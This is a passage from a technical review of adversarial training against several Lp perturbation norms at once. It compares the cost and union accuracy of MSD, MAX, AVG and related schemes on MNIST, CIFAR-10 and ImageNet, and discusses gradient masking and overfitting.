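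A curved loss can change the outcome, since the gradient changes as the perturbation grows. With the MNIST radii of 0.3 for L∞, 2.0 for L2 and 10 for L1, and a gradient of length 1 spread evenly over 50 pixels, a linear loss can rise by at most 2.12 within the L∞ ball, 2.0 within the L2 ball and 1.41 within the L1 ball. But an L1 step raises the loss by 0.113 per iteration, compared with 0.1 for an L2 step and 0.071 for an L∞ step, so MSD starts with L1 even though the L1 ball allows the smallest total rise.

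The outcome depends on which pixels the L1 steps change. If they keep changing the same 20 pixels, those pixels end up 0.5 away from their original values. The L2 and L∞ projections would then undo much of the change, and MSD's loss stays at 1.41. If instead the loss flattens slightly wherever a pixel has already changed, the L1 steps move on to other pixels and leave all 50 changed by about 0.2. That perturbation also lies inside the L2 and L∞ balls. MSD then switches to L2 steps, followed by L∞ steps, and ends with every pixel changed by 0.3 and a loss close to 2.12. In this case MSD moves from ball to ball, as its designers intended, and recovers from a poor start.

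These examples don't show how often MSD falls short on a trained network. One could test this directly by freezing a network, running MSD and the separate attacks on the same images, and counting how often each finds the higher loss. The union accuracy of an MSD-trained network is less direct evidence, because training can go well even when the attack misses the worst perturbation on some images. Maini and colleagues found MSD much easier to tune than MAX or AVG, but Xiao and colleagues observed that its robust test accuracy, like that of MAX, fluctuated between epochs.

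### What each iteration costs

One gradient serves all three norms, which is where MSD saves computation. Each iteration needs a forward and a backward pass for the gradient and then a forward pass for each candidate. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so if a forward pass counts as 1, an iteration of PGD costs 3, an iteration of MSD costs 6 and an iteration of all three attacks in MAX costs 9. (Counting both kinds of pass as equal was harmless for MAX, where every attack step has one of each, but it would overstate the cost of MSD.)

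The times that Croce and Hein measured for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with ten steps per attack, agree well with this count:

| Training | Passes per iteration | Relative cost | Seconds per epoch | Hours for 80 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ attacks only | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1 | 151 | 3.4 |
| MSD | 4 forward, 1 backward | 2 | 306 | 6.8 |
| MAX | 3 forward, 3 backward | 3 | 466 | 10.4 |

Croce and Hein count three forward passes and one backward pass. That is possible if the code saves the network's internal values for all the candidates and reuses the winner's values for the next gradient, but saving them takes more memory.

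Adding a norm to MSD requires one more forward pass per iteration, while adding one to MAX requires a whole extra attack. Dropping L2 from MSD would save about a sixth of the computation. Maini and colleagues tried this on MNIST, and accuracy against PGD attacks fell by 1% in L1 and L∞ and by 2% in L2, so the L2 candidate helped a little even against attacks in the other norms. On CIFAR-10, where the L2 step is too small to give the highest loss before projection, it would be worth counting how often MSD selects the L2 candidate.

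MSD needs little computation per norm, but this doesn't carry over to every kind of attack. All the norms in MSD share one set of pixel changes. Simulated fog or snow adjusts a weather effect instead, so there is no obvious common perturbation to pass from one attack to the next. Wang and colleagues did not include MSD in their experiment with 21 attacks.

The original version of MSD was also far slower than one would expect from these ratios, because Maini and colleagues ran 50 iterations per batch. *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (Patil, Tuttle and colleagues, 2021) timed 50 epochs of training on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of attack steps. The table gives the total time in minutes on one graphics card.

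| Attack steps | MSD | AVG |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,693 | 4,217 |
| 20 | 690 | 1,834 |
| 10 | 342 | 956 |
| 5 | 185 | 489 |

L∞ training for the same number of epochs took 177 minutes, so MSD with 50 steps took almost ten times as long. One would expect this ratio if the L∞ attack had ten steps, because MSD would then run five times as many iterations, each requiring twice as much computation. AVG took at least about two and a half times as long as MSD. This gap is wider than the pass count would suggest and wider than Croce and Hein measured, so the implementations probably differ in other ways.

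Using fewer steps saved time but badly weakened the defence. Union accuracy fell from 47.0% with 50 steps to 33.3% with 10 and 12.6% with 5. Small step sizes may explain part of the drop. At the original sizes, five steps can cover at most half of the L∞ radius, a fifth of the L2 radius and less than half of the L1 radius, so the attack would end well inside every ball. Croce and Hein used ten steps with larger L∞ and L2 step sizes, and their fine-tuned MSD network reached 42.6%.

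Patil and colleagues propose training on L∞ attacks only, rather than on several norms, and adding random noise to the input. Their method adjusts the strength of the noise for each colour value during training, and takes about 10% longer than plain L∞ training.

In 2022, Sriramanan, Gor and Feizi, in *Toward Efficient Robust Training against Union of ℓp Threat Models*, cut the attack to a single step per batch. Their method penalizes how far the attack shifts the network's outputs and increases the L1 radius from 0 to 12 during training. They report union accuracy similar to the multi-step methods.

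## What union accuracy each scheme has reached

Published comparisons rank these schemes differently. In the most complete one, from 2022, MAX and MSD both reach a union accuracy of about 44% on CIFAR-10, while SAT and AVG reach about 40%. In a 2020 comparison, MSD beat MAX by 12 points on the same dataset with nearly the same radii.

### MAX against AVG in 2019

Tramèr and Boneh trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 80,000 steps, or about 205 epochs. They used radii of 4/255 for L∞ and 2000/255 (7.84) for L1, both smaller than the values that later became common. They tested each network on 1,000 images, using PGD for L∞ and three attacks for L1, one of which needs no gradients. PGD and the L1 attack SLIDE ran for 100 steps from 20 random starting points.

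| Training | No attack | Union |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 92.0 | 16.4 |
| L1 only | 90.8 | 53.1 |
| AVG | 91.1 | 59.4 |
| MAX | 91.2 | 61.1 |

Tramèr and Boneh compare these figures with a ceiling, which is the union accuracy one network would have if it matched the best single-norm network in each norm and its failures overlapped as much as possible. This equals the lower of the two single-norm accuracies, which are 71.0% for L∞ and 66.2% for L1. MAX falls 5.1 points short of the 66.2% ceiling. The ceiling depends on how well the single-norm networks were trained, and better L1 training would have raised it.

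For both schemes, union accuracy was only about three points below the accuracy averaged over the two norms. Tramèr and Boneh infer that most images withstand either both kinds of attack or neither, and suggest that some images are easier to classify robustly.

MAX leads AVG by 1.7 points, or 17 of the 1,000 test images. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

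which is 1.5 points for p = 0.611 and n = 1,000. A 95% interval for MAX therefore runs from about 58% to 64%. With the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images, the standard error would be 0.5 points.

Comparing two networks on the same images is more precise, because images that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. If, out of n images, b are ones that only the first network gets right and c are ones that only the second gets right, the difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of about √(b + c)/n. A lead of 17 images is significant at the 5% level only if the networks disagree on at most 75 images. The paper does not report how many they disagree on, so this result alone is weak evidence for MAX.

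MAX also beat AVG in the paper's other experiments. With L1, L2 and L∞ attacks on MNIST, MAX reached 52.4% and AVG 49.9%. With L∞ attacks plus small rotations and shifts, MAX led by 83.8% to 82.9% on MNIST and by 65.7% to 65.2% on CIFAR-10. MAX led in all four comparisons, by at most 2.5 points.

### MSD's large lead in 2020

Maini and colleagues trained classifiers with MSD, MAX and AVG on all three norms. On MNIST they used a small convolutional network and radii of 0.3 for L∞, 2.0 for L2 and 10 for L1. On CIFAR-10 they trained a ResNet-18 for 50 epochs with radii of 0.03, 0.5 and 12. They tested on the first 1,000 test images with 15 attacks, most of them run from ten random starting points, and counted an image as correct only if the model classified it correctly under every attack.

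| Training | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, union | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSD | 98.3 | 58.4 | 81.1 | 47.0 |
| MAX | 98.6 | 42.1 | 81.0 | 34.9 |
| AVG | 99.1 | 34.9 | 84.6 | 40.6 |

These differences are too large to be explained by the choice of test images. Even if we ignore that the networks were tested on the same images, the standard error of a difference is about 2.2 points. On CIFAR-10, MSD leads AVG by nearly three standard errors and MAX by more than five. The table does not show how much the results would vary if training were repeated, because each figure comes from a single network.

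MAX beats AVG on MNIST and loses to it on CIFAR-10, which Maini and colleagues take as a sign that both schemes are unreliable. Their search over MNIST settings, which gave so few good MAX runs, points the same way. It covered 24 combinations of step sizes for each scheme, and about 40% of the MSD runs had a worst-case accuracy above 50%. (Gradient masking explains much of this on MNIST.)

In an appendix, Maini and colleagues compare MSD with the networks from Tramèr and Boneh's 2019 paper. The MSD network they trained for the two-norm CIFAR-10 task scored 63.2%, against 61.1% for the older MAX network and 59.4% for AVG. On MNIST, MSD scored 65.2%, against 52.4% for MAX and 49.9% for AVG. Maini and colleagues copied the older figures from the 2019 paper and tested MSD without random restarts, believing that this matched the earlier tests. But Tramèr and Boneh describe using 20 restarts on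 CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST. Maini and colleagues estimate that up to ten restarts lower accuracy by 5 to 10 points, so MSD probably faced an easier test, and its 2.1-point lead on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence that it is better. The MNIST lead is more reliable, because the same MSD network still scored 58.4% under the stricter 15-attack test, six points above the older MAX network's figure.

### All four schemes under one protocol in 2022

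Croce and Hein compared all four schemes on CIFAR-10 with the usual radii, along with their own scheme, E-AT, which draws each batch's attack from L1 and L∞ only. They trained a ResNet-18 three times with each scheme, for 80 epochs each time, and tested it with the two versions of APGD from AutoAttack. The appendix repeats the comparison on a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, and adds MNG-AC, Madaan and colleagues' method, which combines SAT with learned noise and a consistency loss. The ± values are standard deviations over runs, and the times are for one graphics card.

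| Training | ResNet-18, no attack | ResNet-18, union | Seconds per epoch | WideResNet, no attack | WideResNet, union | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAX | 80.4 | 44.0 ± 0.7 | 466 | 79.9 | 47.4 ± 0.8 | 2,479 |
| MSD | 81.1 | 43.9 ± 0.8 | 306 | 80.6 | 46.9 ± 0.1 | 1,554 |
| E-AT | 81.9 | 42.4 ± 0.7 | 160 | 79.9 | 46.4 ± 0.3 | 921 |
| SAT | 83.9 | 40.4 ± 0.7 | 161 | 80.5 | 45.7 ± 0.6 | 925 |
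| AVG | 84.6 | 40.1 ± 0.8 | 479 | 82.5 | 45.1 ± 1.1 | 2,771 |
| MNG-AC | – | – | – | 81.3 | 43.3 ± 0.7 | 1,500 |

On the ResNet-18, MAX and MSD are nearly tied, as are SAT and AVG. The first pair leads the second by about 3.5 points, several times the variation between runs. The lead would also be hard to explain by the choice of test images. Croce and Hein give a test size of 1,000 for some of their experiments but none for this one. If this one also used 1,000 images, MAX's 3.6-point lead over SAT would be significant unless the two networks disagreed on more than a third of them.

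The higher a scheme's union accuracy, the lower its accuracy on unaltered (clean) images. MAX's union accuracy is 3.9 points higher than AVG's, but its clean accuracy is 4.2 points lower. SAT nearly matches AVG on both measures with a third of the computation, so there is little reason to use AVG for these three norms. MSD matches MAX in about two-thirds of the time.

The ceiling on union accuracy, taken from single-norm training, is 48.1% for the ResNet-18 and 52.0% for the larger network, and L∞ is the limiting norm in both cases. MAX falls 4.1 and 4.6 points short of these ceilings, close to the 5.1-point gap in 2019. The gap between the best scheme and the ceiling is about as large as the gap between the worst and best schemes. Even a perfect scheme could gain only about four points on the ResNet-18 unless L∞ training itself improved.

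The schemes are closer together on the larger network, where MAX's lead over SAT shrinks to 1.7 points. The training recipe also changed, so the size of the network may not be the reason. Croce and Hein trained the WideResNet for only 30 epochs and kept the final weights, whereas for the ResNet-18 they kept the most robust weights from each run. They also switched to the TRADES loss, which penalizes the network for giving different predictions on an image and its attacked version.

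When computing time is limited, using a larger network may help more than using a scheme that needs more computation. At the measured speeds, 30 epochs of SAT on the WideResNet take 7.7 hours and give a union accuracy of 45.7%, while 80 epochs of MAX on the ResNet-18 take 10.4 hours and give 44.0%. Their clean accuracies differ by no more than 0.1 points. However, the larger network is slower to run after training, and part of its advantage may come from the different training recipe.

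MNG-AC did worse than plain SAT here, although Madaan and colleagues had found it 6.4 points better. Croce and Hein ran the original MNG-AC code with a larger L1 radius, so MNG-AC still trained on its older attacks while SAT trained on APGD. That difference is a likely reason for the reversal, though the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

The paper gives two figures for MAX on the ResNet-18. Both tables list 44.0%, but the appendix text gives 43.3% while referring to one of those tables. At 43.3%, MAX would be slightly behind MSD but still ahead of SAT and AVG.

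### Three epochs of fine-tuning

Full training isn't always necessary. Croce and Hein also took ResNet-18 networks trained on a single norm and trained each one for three more epochs with every scheme. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the resulting union accuracies over five random seeds.

| Starting network | Before | MAX | MSD | E-AT | SAT | AVG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
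| L∞-trained | 7.7 | 42.2 ± 0.6 | 42.6 ± 0.2 | 42.2 ± 0.8 | 41.0 ± 0.3 | 40.6 ± 0.4 |
| L2-trained | 23.1 | 40.0 ± 0.3 | 39.0 ± 0.5 | 39.4 ± 0.7 | 37.2 ± 0.4 | 36.8 ± 0.4 |
| L1-trained | 22.0 | 41.5 ± 0.4 | 41.5 ± 0.5 | 40.3 ± 0.3 | 38.2 ± 0.6 | 38.5 ± 0.5 |

MAX and MSD beat SAT and AVG by 1.2 to 3.3 points from every starting point, and neither MAX nor MSD is consistently better than the other. The L∞-trained network starts with by far the lowest union accuracy but ends with the highest under every scheme. Croce and Hein attribute this to the network already having L∞ robustness, which is difficult to achieve.

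Clean accuracy follows the same pattern as in full training. When training starts from the L∞-trained network, MAX and MSD both end at 82.2%, SAT at 83.5% and AVG at 84.2%.

With an L∞-trained network already at hand, three epochs of MSD take about 15 minutes. Training that network first brings the total to 3.6 hours for a union accuracy of 42.6%, compared with 6.8 hours and 43.9% for MSD from scratch. Longer fine-tuning closes most of the gap. Fifteen epochs of E-AT gave a union accuracy of 43.2% and a clean accuracy of 84.6%, for a total of about four hours. MAX from scratch has only 0.8 points more union accuracy, 4.2 points less clean accuracy, and takes more than twice as long. (The paper gives no spread for the 15-epoch result, so a difference of 0.8 points could be chance.)

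An ordinary network is a much worse starting point for E-AT. After three epochs, one reached a union accuracy of 29.8%, and its clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 66.6%. After 15 epochs, union accuracy was 40.0% and clean accuracy was 76.0%.

### Why MSD's lead over MAX vanished

On CIFAR-10, MSD was 12.1 points ahead of MAX in the 2020 paper and 0.1 points behind it in the 2022 paper. MSD's union accuracy fell from 47.0% to 43.9%, while MAX's rose from 34.9% to 44.0%. MAX's 9.1-point gain accounts for about three-quarters of the change in the gap, even though the test had become harder.

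**Test attacks.** Stronger attacks lowered MSD's score. Croce and Hein tested the original MSD network from 2020 and measured a union accuracy of 41.4% instead of 47.0%, a drop they attribute to their attacks. A small part of it may come from the L∞ radius, which was 8/255 (0.0314) in their test and 0.03 in the 2020 paper. If accuracy falls linearly from 82.1% with no attack to 43.1% under an L∞ attack at 8/255, the larger radius lowers L∞ accuracy by about 1.7 points.

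Newer tests may lower the figure further. In 2026, Scionis and colleagues measured 35.5% accuracy against L∞ attacks for a network that Maini and colleagues had trained on all three norms. The network's union accuracy can be no higher than that.

MAX must have improved because the two groups trained it differently. The 2022 attacks were stronger, so the original MAX network would probably have scored below 34.9% under them, and the original MSD network would still have beaten it.

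Maini and colleagues trained MAX and AVG on CIFAR-10 with an L2 radius of 0.3 but tested them at 0.5, the radius they used to train MSD. The paper says they chose the smaller radius to balance the norms, and that it gave the best MAX and AVG networks. It could still have handicapped these older schemes, but the paper has no results for MAX trained at 0.5, so the size of any effect is unknown.

The L2 radius probably had little effect on MAX's union accuracy, because MAX almost never selected the L2 attack at a radius of 0.5 in Croce and Hein's training runs. AVG trains on L2 perturbations in every update, so it should be more sensitive to the radius, yet its union accuracy was almost the same in both papers, at 40.6% and 40.1%.

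In 2020, MAX training on CIFAR-10 stopped early, at epoch 45 of 50, because accuracy was best there. This should have helped MAX. In 2022 every scheme had a similar advantage, since Croce and Hein kept the most robust weights from each run. On MNIST, MAX training stopped after four of the planned 15 epochs to try to correct an existing imbalance, because further training favoured L∞ robustness at the expense of the other norms.

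The 2020 MAX network trained on attacks with four to five times as many steps as those used for the 2022 version, so too few steps can't explain MAX's weaker result in 2020.

**The L1 attack used in training** is the most plausible cause. Training on the 2020 attack alone failed to produce general L1 robustness, while the 2022 version of MAX used SLIDE, whose steps are usually denser. A weak L1 attack also hurts MAX more than AVG, because AVG trains on L1 perturbations whatever their loss. The 2020 results fit this explanation: MAX's L1 accuracy was about 15 points below AVG's, though both trained on the same kind of L1 attack.

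In 2019, Tramèr and Boneh trained MAX with SLIDE, and it beat AVG and came within about two points of MSD. MAX beat AVG in all four experiments from 2019, in all five from 2022 that trained both schemes, and in the SVHN experiment of Madaan and colleagues. The only exceptions among these comparisons involve the 2020 networks, which suggests that something specific to their training lowered MAX's union accuracy.

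But none of these experiments changes only the L1 attack. The 2022 training also ran for 80 epochs instead of 50, with a different learning-rate schedule and softplus as the activation function. MSD did well in 2020 with the same kind of L1 step, perhaps because MSD uses an L1 step whenever it gives a higher loss than the other steps at that iteration, whereas MAX uses the L1 attack only if its final loss is higher than the other attacks'. Repeating the 2020 MAX training with only the L1 attack changed to SLIDE would test the effect of the L1 attack directly.

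On MNIST, by contrast, MSD kept its lead over MAX. When Croce and Hein ran the full AutoAttack on the 2020 networks, union accuracy fell from 58.4% to 48.7% for MSD, from 42.1% to 20.3% for MAX, and from 34.9% to 21.1% for AVG. MSD's lead over MAX therefore grew from 16 to 28 percentage points. Because these are the original networks, the experiment doesn't show how MAX would do on MNIST if it were trained with a better L1 attack.

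SAT's result suggests that the choice of attack matters on MNIST too. Croce and Hein trained SAT with 50 steps of APGD for L1, and it reached 53.9 ± 1.3%, about five points above the 2020 MSD network. Fine-tuning an L2-trained network with E-AT for five epochs gave 56.2 ± 1.2%.

### Larger networks and ImageNet

The network and the training data can affect union accuracy more than the scheme does. Croce and Hein fine-tuned published networks, each robust to one norm, with E-AT for three epochs on CIFAR-10. They tested on 1,000 images, so each figure has a 95% margin of error of about three points.

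| L∞-trained starting network | Extra training images | Union before | Union after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | no | 5.0 | 43.4 |
| WideResNet-34-20 | no | 8.5 | 46.2 |
| WideResNet-28-10 (Carmon and colleagues) | yes | 8.0 | 48.7 |
| WideResNet-28-10 (Gowal and colleagues) | yes | 10.8 | 50.1 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | yes | 8.1 | 51.2 |

The gap between 43.4% and 51.2% is twice the gap between the best and worst schemes on the ResNet-18. The 51.2% was the best published union accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2022. The largest network took more than 10,000 seconds per epoch with the extra images, so three epochs took over eight hours. Running three attacks per batch would have taken about a day.

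On the full ImageNet, Croce and Hein fine-tuned for a single epoch, with radii of 4/255, 2 and 255. E-AT reached 21.7% with an L∞-trained ResNet-50 and 26.7% with XCiT-S, a small vision transformer. SAT was about two points behind E-AT on both ResNet-50 networks where the paper compares them. The paper has no ImageNet results for MAX, AVG or MSD.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer papers usually rerun only one or two of the four schemes. Yan and colleagues reached 40.4% union accuracy in 2026 by drawing one attack per batch from L1 and L∞, close to the 42.4% that Croce and Hein reached with the same kind of draw in 2022. On a small network, the schemes that need less compute thus perform about as well as before.

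*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reruns MSD on two harder datasets and tests it with AutoAttack. For CIFAR-100 it uses a WideResNet-28-10 and the usual radii. For ImageNet-100 it uses a small vision transformer and radii of 4/255 for L∞, 2.0 for L2 and 75 for L1.

| Method | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, union | ImageNet-100, no attack | ImageNet-100, union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSD | 54.7 | 15.2 | 69.9 | 35.8 |
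| ERMC | 55.7 | 15.9 | 67.2 | 37.5 |
| Robust CurveMoE | 58.3 | 18.2 | 73.6 | 39.7 |

ERMC and Robust CurveMoE start with one L1-trained and one L∞-trained network and search for a path between their weights along which the loss stays low. ERMC picks a single network from this path. Robust CurveMoE takes several versions of the most sensitive layers from different points on the path, and a small router selects one version for each image. Using five such layers instead of three raises Robust CurveMoE's union accuracy to 19.5% on CIFAR-100 and 42.9% on ImageNet-100.

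MSD's 15.2% on CIFAR-100 is about a third of the 46.9% it reached on CIFAR-10 with the same architecture and radii. The training recipes differ, but most of the drop probably comes from distinguishing 100 classes instead of ten. The ImageNet-100 figures aren't comparable with those for the full ImageNet, because the full dataset has ten times as many classes and the L1 radius used with it was more than three times as large.

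Robust CurveMoE's lead over MSD on CIFAR-100 may not be real. The paper also tests an L∞ attack that pushes the router towards the version specialized in L1 robustness, and accuracy under this attack is 14.6% on CIFAR-100 and 38.2% on ImageNet-100. These figures appear to describe the whole model at the usual L∞ radius. If they do, its true union accuracy can't exceed them. At these upper limits, it would be slightly below MSD on CIFAR-100 but still lead by more than two points on ImageNet-100. The method also needs much more training than a single network, with stages that add up to 400 epochs on CIFAR-100.

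Some recent figures labelled "union", such as those in *Generalist++*, are averages over norms and can't be compared with the union accuracies here. For the ResNet-18 that Croce and Hein trained with MAX, the average over norms is 53.4%, more than nine points above the union accuracy.

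## How training goes wrong and how to notice it

On MNIST, the AVG network of Maini and colleagues classified 66.5% of test images correctly under PGD attacks in the L1 norm, but only 45.4% under the pointwise attack, which stays in the same L1 ball but uses no gradients. Training had used PGD, so this weakness did not show up in the training loss. Other failures are easier to see, as long as you record more than the average loss.

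### Gradient masking on MNIST

Gradient masking means that strong perturbations exist but the gradients don't lead to them. Tramèr and Boneh found the cause on MNIST in the first layer of a network trained on L∞ attacks with a radius of 0.3. Almost all the filters in that layer have tiny weights. Three of them have a single large weight, so each responds to one pixel at a time. For a pixel value x, such a filter computes one of

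$$h(x)=\max\big(0,\;a(x-0.3)\big)\qquad\text{or}\qquad h(x)=\max\big(0,\;a(x-0.7)\big),\qquad a>0.$$

A thresholding filter outputs zero until the pixel passes its threshold. Most MNIST pixels are either 0 (the black background) or 1 (the white digit). An L∞ attack can raise a black pixel to 0.3 at most and lower a white one to 0.7 at most, so it almost never switches a filter on or off, and the resulting L∞ robustness is real.

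L1 and L2 attacks can change a pixel by more than 0.3. An L1 budget of 10 is enough to turn ten black pixels white, which would switch on the filters at those pixels. But the slope of h is zero below the threshold, so the gradient at a black pixel contains almost no information about what would happen at brighter values. In the L1 attack of Maini and colleagues, one step moves 5 to 20 pixels by 0.8 in total, or 0.04 to 0.16 each. Without useful gradient information to guide it, the attack would have to pick the same pixel two to eight times before the filter reacted.

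Gradient-free attacks avoid the problem. The pointwise attack starts from an image so noisy that the network gets it wrong, then restores pixels one by one as long as the image stays misclassified. The boundary attack, which is common for L2, starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original along the border between the classes.

Tramèr and Boneh ran PGD and the boundary attack on networks trained against a single norm. Against L2 PGD, their L∞-trained network kept 78.1% accuracy and their L2-trained network kept 74.7%, even though the first had never trained on an L2 attack. Against the boundary attack, the L∞-trained network kept only 14.0%, while the L2-trained network kept 81.7%. Judged by PGD alone, thresholding is a better solution to the L2 training problem than genuine robustness, and L2 training happened not to find it.

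AVG and MAX also train on L∞ attacks, which directly encourages the network to learn thresholding filters. Once these filters form, the L∞ loss falls because the network is more robust to L∞ attacks, but the L1 and L2 losses fall because those attacks no longer find strong perturbations. All three losses are then low, so neither their average (AVG) nor their maximum (MAX) shows whether the network is robust to all three types of attack.

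The table lists L1 accuracy for four of the MNIST networks that Maini and colleagues trained. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under each of PGD, the pointwise attack and salt-and-pepper noise.

| Training | PGD | Pointwise attack | All L1 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 61.8 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| AVG | 66.5 | 45.4 | 39.2 |
| MAX | 61.2 | 65.3 | 52.6 |
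| MSD | 70.4 | 70.7 | 65.0 |

Adding the gradient-free attacks to PGD lowers MAX's accuracy by 8.6 points, because they break images that PGD does not. The pointwise attack is weaker than PGD on its own, so comparing only those two results could miss masking. A check for masking should therefore compare PGD alone with all the attacks combined, image by image.

The AVG and MAX figures already include Maini and colleagues' attempts to reduce masking. They enlarged the L1 radius in training from 10 to 12 for both schemes and strengthened the L1 attack for MAX. These changes reduced the number of thresholding filters, but the table shows that they didn't remove the masking. With MSD, adjusting the step sizes was enough to improve accuracy against the pointwise attack. Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on gradient-free attacks or extending defences with provable guarantees to several norms. Both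 would take a lot of computation, and provable guarantees are much weaker than the robustness that adversarial training achieves in practice.

### Why CIFAR-10 is different

Thresholding works on MNIST because the pixels are far from the threshold and a digit remains readable in pure black and white. Pixel values in photographs cover the whole range. If they were evenly spread, about 6% of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image would lie within 8/255 of any threshold, so an L∞ attack of that size could push roughly 190 of them across it. Thresholding would also discard shades that the network needs to recognize the object.

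On CIFAR-10, the 2020 AVG network had 77.0% accuracy under the pointwise attack and 54.0% under PGD in L1. For AVG, MAX and MSD, adding the gradient-free L1 attacks to PGD lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Tramèr and Boneh saw the same pattern on their CIFAR-10 networks.

The exception is the network that Maini and colleagues trained on L1 attacks alone, which resisted the L1 attack used in training but not the pointwise attack. Overfitting to one kind of L1 attack is a more likely cause than thresholding, because other gradient-based attacks also broke this network. Its accuracy was 29.8% under Maini and colleagues' own L∞ version of PGD, but 0.6% under the version in Foolbox, a library of attacks. The remedy for such overfitting is to use a better L1 attack in training.

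### Sensitivity to step sizes

MSD was easier to tune than MAX and AVG in an MNIST search by Maini and colleagues, which covered every combination of four L1, two L2 and three L∞ step sizes. They trained each network for 15 epochs and measured its accuracy against the union of three PGD attacks and the pointwise attack. About 10% of the MAX runs exceeded 40% accuracy, while about 40% of the MSD runs exceeded 50%.

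The search mostly measured how often each scheme produced masked gradients. Nearly all the networks stayed above 50% against the PGD attacks alone, and the pointwise attack caused most of the drop. Anyone tuning the step sizes with PGD alone would have found almost every setting acceptable.

The comparison may also be a little unfair to MAX. Its best MNIST network came from epoch four, while the search trained for 15 epochs. If the scores came from the final weights, which the paper doesn't specify, they understate how well MAX performs with early stopping. With one run per setting, chance also affects the scores.

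No one appears to have repeated this search on CIFAR-10 or anything larger. Later studies have instead repeated training at one setting with different random seeds. When Croce and Hein fine-tuned an L∞-trained network with the four schemes, the standard deviation of union accuracy was at most 0.6 points. In *Robust CurveMoE*, MSD's was 0.45 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.26 on ImageNet-100. These small spreads show that a given setting produces repeatable results, but they are little evidence of how many settings work. The claim that MSD is easier to tune therefore still rests on MNIST, where masking is unusually common.

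### Drift towards one norm late in training

Maini and colleagues stopped MAX training on MNIST after epoch four because the network was shifting towards L∞ robustness. This shift also made the network vulnerable to gradient-free attacks. A feedback loop could explain this. As thresholding filters form, the L1 and L2 attacks reach lower losses, so MAX selects their perturbations less often. Training then concentrates on L∞ perturbations, which strengthens the filters further. The paper doesn't test this explanation, but it would be easy to check whether the share of images on which MAX selects the L∞ attack rises while accuracy under the pointwise attack falls.

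Early stopping limits the damage, but the network can miss the period of small updates in which it would usually settle. In these runs the learning rate climbed for six epochs and then fell for nine. Training of the MAX network stopped when the rate was two-thirds of its peak, so the network never had that period. It ended with 51.0% accuracy against L∞ attacks, compared with 62.7% for MSD and 90.3% for the L∞-trained network.

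Schemes that sample one attack per batch can also drift when the same norm comes up several times in a row, but accuracy can swing for other reasons. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned networks on SVHN in their study of 21 attacks, accuracy was unstable for about the first six epochs under every method they plotted and had largely settled by the tenth. They attribute this to a loss surface that training has not yet smoothed. Their constant learning rate of 0.1 may also have contributed. Comparing methods after only two or three epochs of similar training would be of little use.

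Early stopping also needs a set of images for choosing the checkpoint. Tramèr and Boneh set aside 1,000 images from the CIFAR-10 test set for this. Accuracy measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so if ten equally good checkpoints had independent measurement errors, the highest-scoring one would score about 2.3 points too high on average. The real bias is smaller because neighbouring checkpoints fail on many of the same images. The final union accuracy should still be measured on images not used to choose the checkpoint.

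### Memorization

Tramèr and Boneh suspect that their AVG and MAX networks reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 by memorizing images, because the networks couldn't learn features that withstand both L1 and L∞ attacks. The long training may also have contributed. Adversarial training on one norm has a similar problem called robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images after it starts to fall on test images.

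Perfect training accuracy doesn't prove that memorization has done harm, however. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, analyse a simplified transformer whose input consists of one informative patch and several patches of noise. They prove that it can reach almost zero loss on attacked training images and still have a low error on attacked test images, which they bound by

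$$\exp\!\Big(-C\,d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\big(1-\tfrac{\tau}{\lVert\mu\rVert}\big)^2\Big).$$

Here d is the dimension of a patch, SNR is the strength of the signal relative to the noise, ‖μ‖ is the length of the signal, τ is the attack radius and C is a constant. When the radius is half the length of the signal, the exponent is a quarter of its value without an attack. As the radius approaches the length of the signal, the bound approaches 1, where it guarantees nothing.

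The proof assumes a strong signal, a very high-dimensional network and an attacker who uses a single norm, L2 or higher, so it doesn't cover L1 attacks or a union of norms. It does show that training accuracy alone isn't enough to decide when to stop training, and that the curve to watch is accuracy under attack on held-out images. If that curve is still rising, 100% training accuracy is not a reason to stop.

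### What stability theory says about the gap

Algorithmic stability can bound the gap between training and test loss. Training is uniformly stable with constant s if replacing one training image, while keeping the same random choices, never changes the trained network's loss on any image by more than s. The expected gap is then at most s. Harmful memorization makes training unstable, because the loss on an image then depends heavily on whether that image was in the training set.

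For stochastic gradient descent, one can find s by counting steps. Suppose that each step uses one image and has step size α, the loss is convex in the weights, and its gradient is never longer than L. Suppose also that the gradient changes by at most β times the distance the weights move, so a small β means a smooth loss. If α is at most 1/β, a step on an image that both sets contain never moves the two networks further apart. Only the image that differs can do so, by at most 2αL, and it comes up once in n steps on average. After T steps the networks are on average at most 2αLT/n apart, which gives

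$$\text{gap}\;\le\;\frac{2L^2\alpha T}{n}.$$

Xiao and colleagues prove this bound for the average loss over L1, L2 and L∞ attacks. Doubling the number of training images halves the possible gap, and doubling the number of steps doubles it, which gives a theoretical justification for early stopping.

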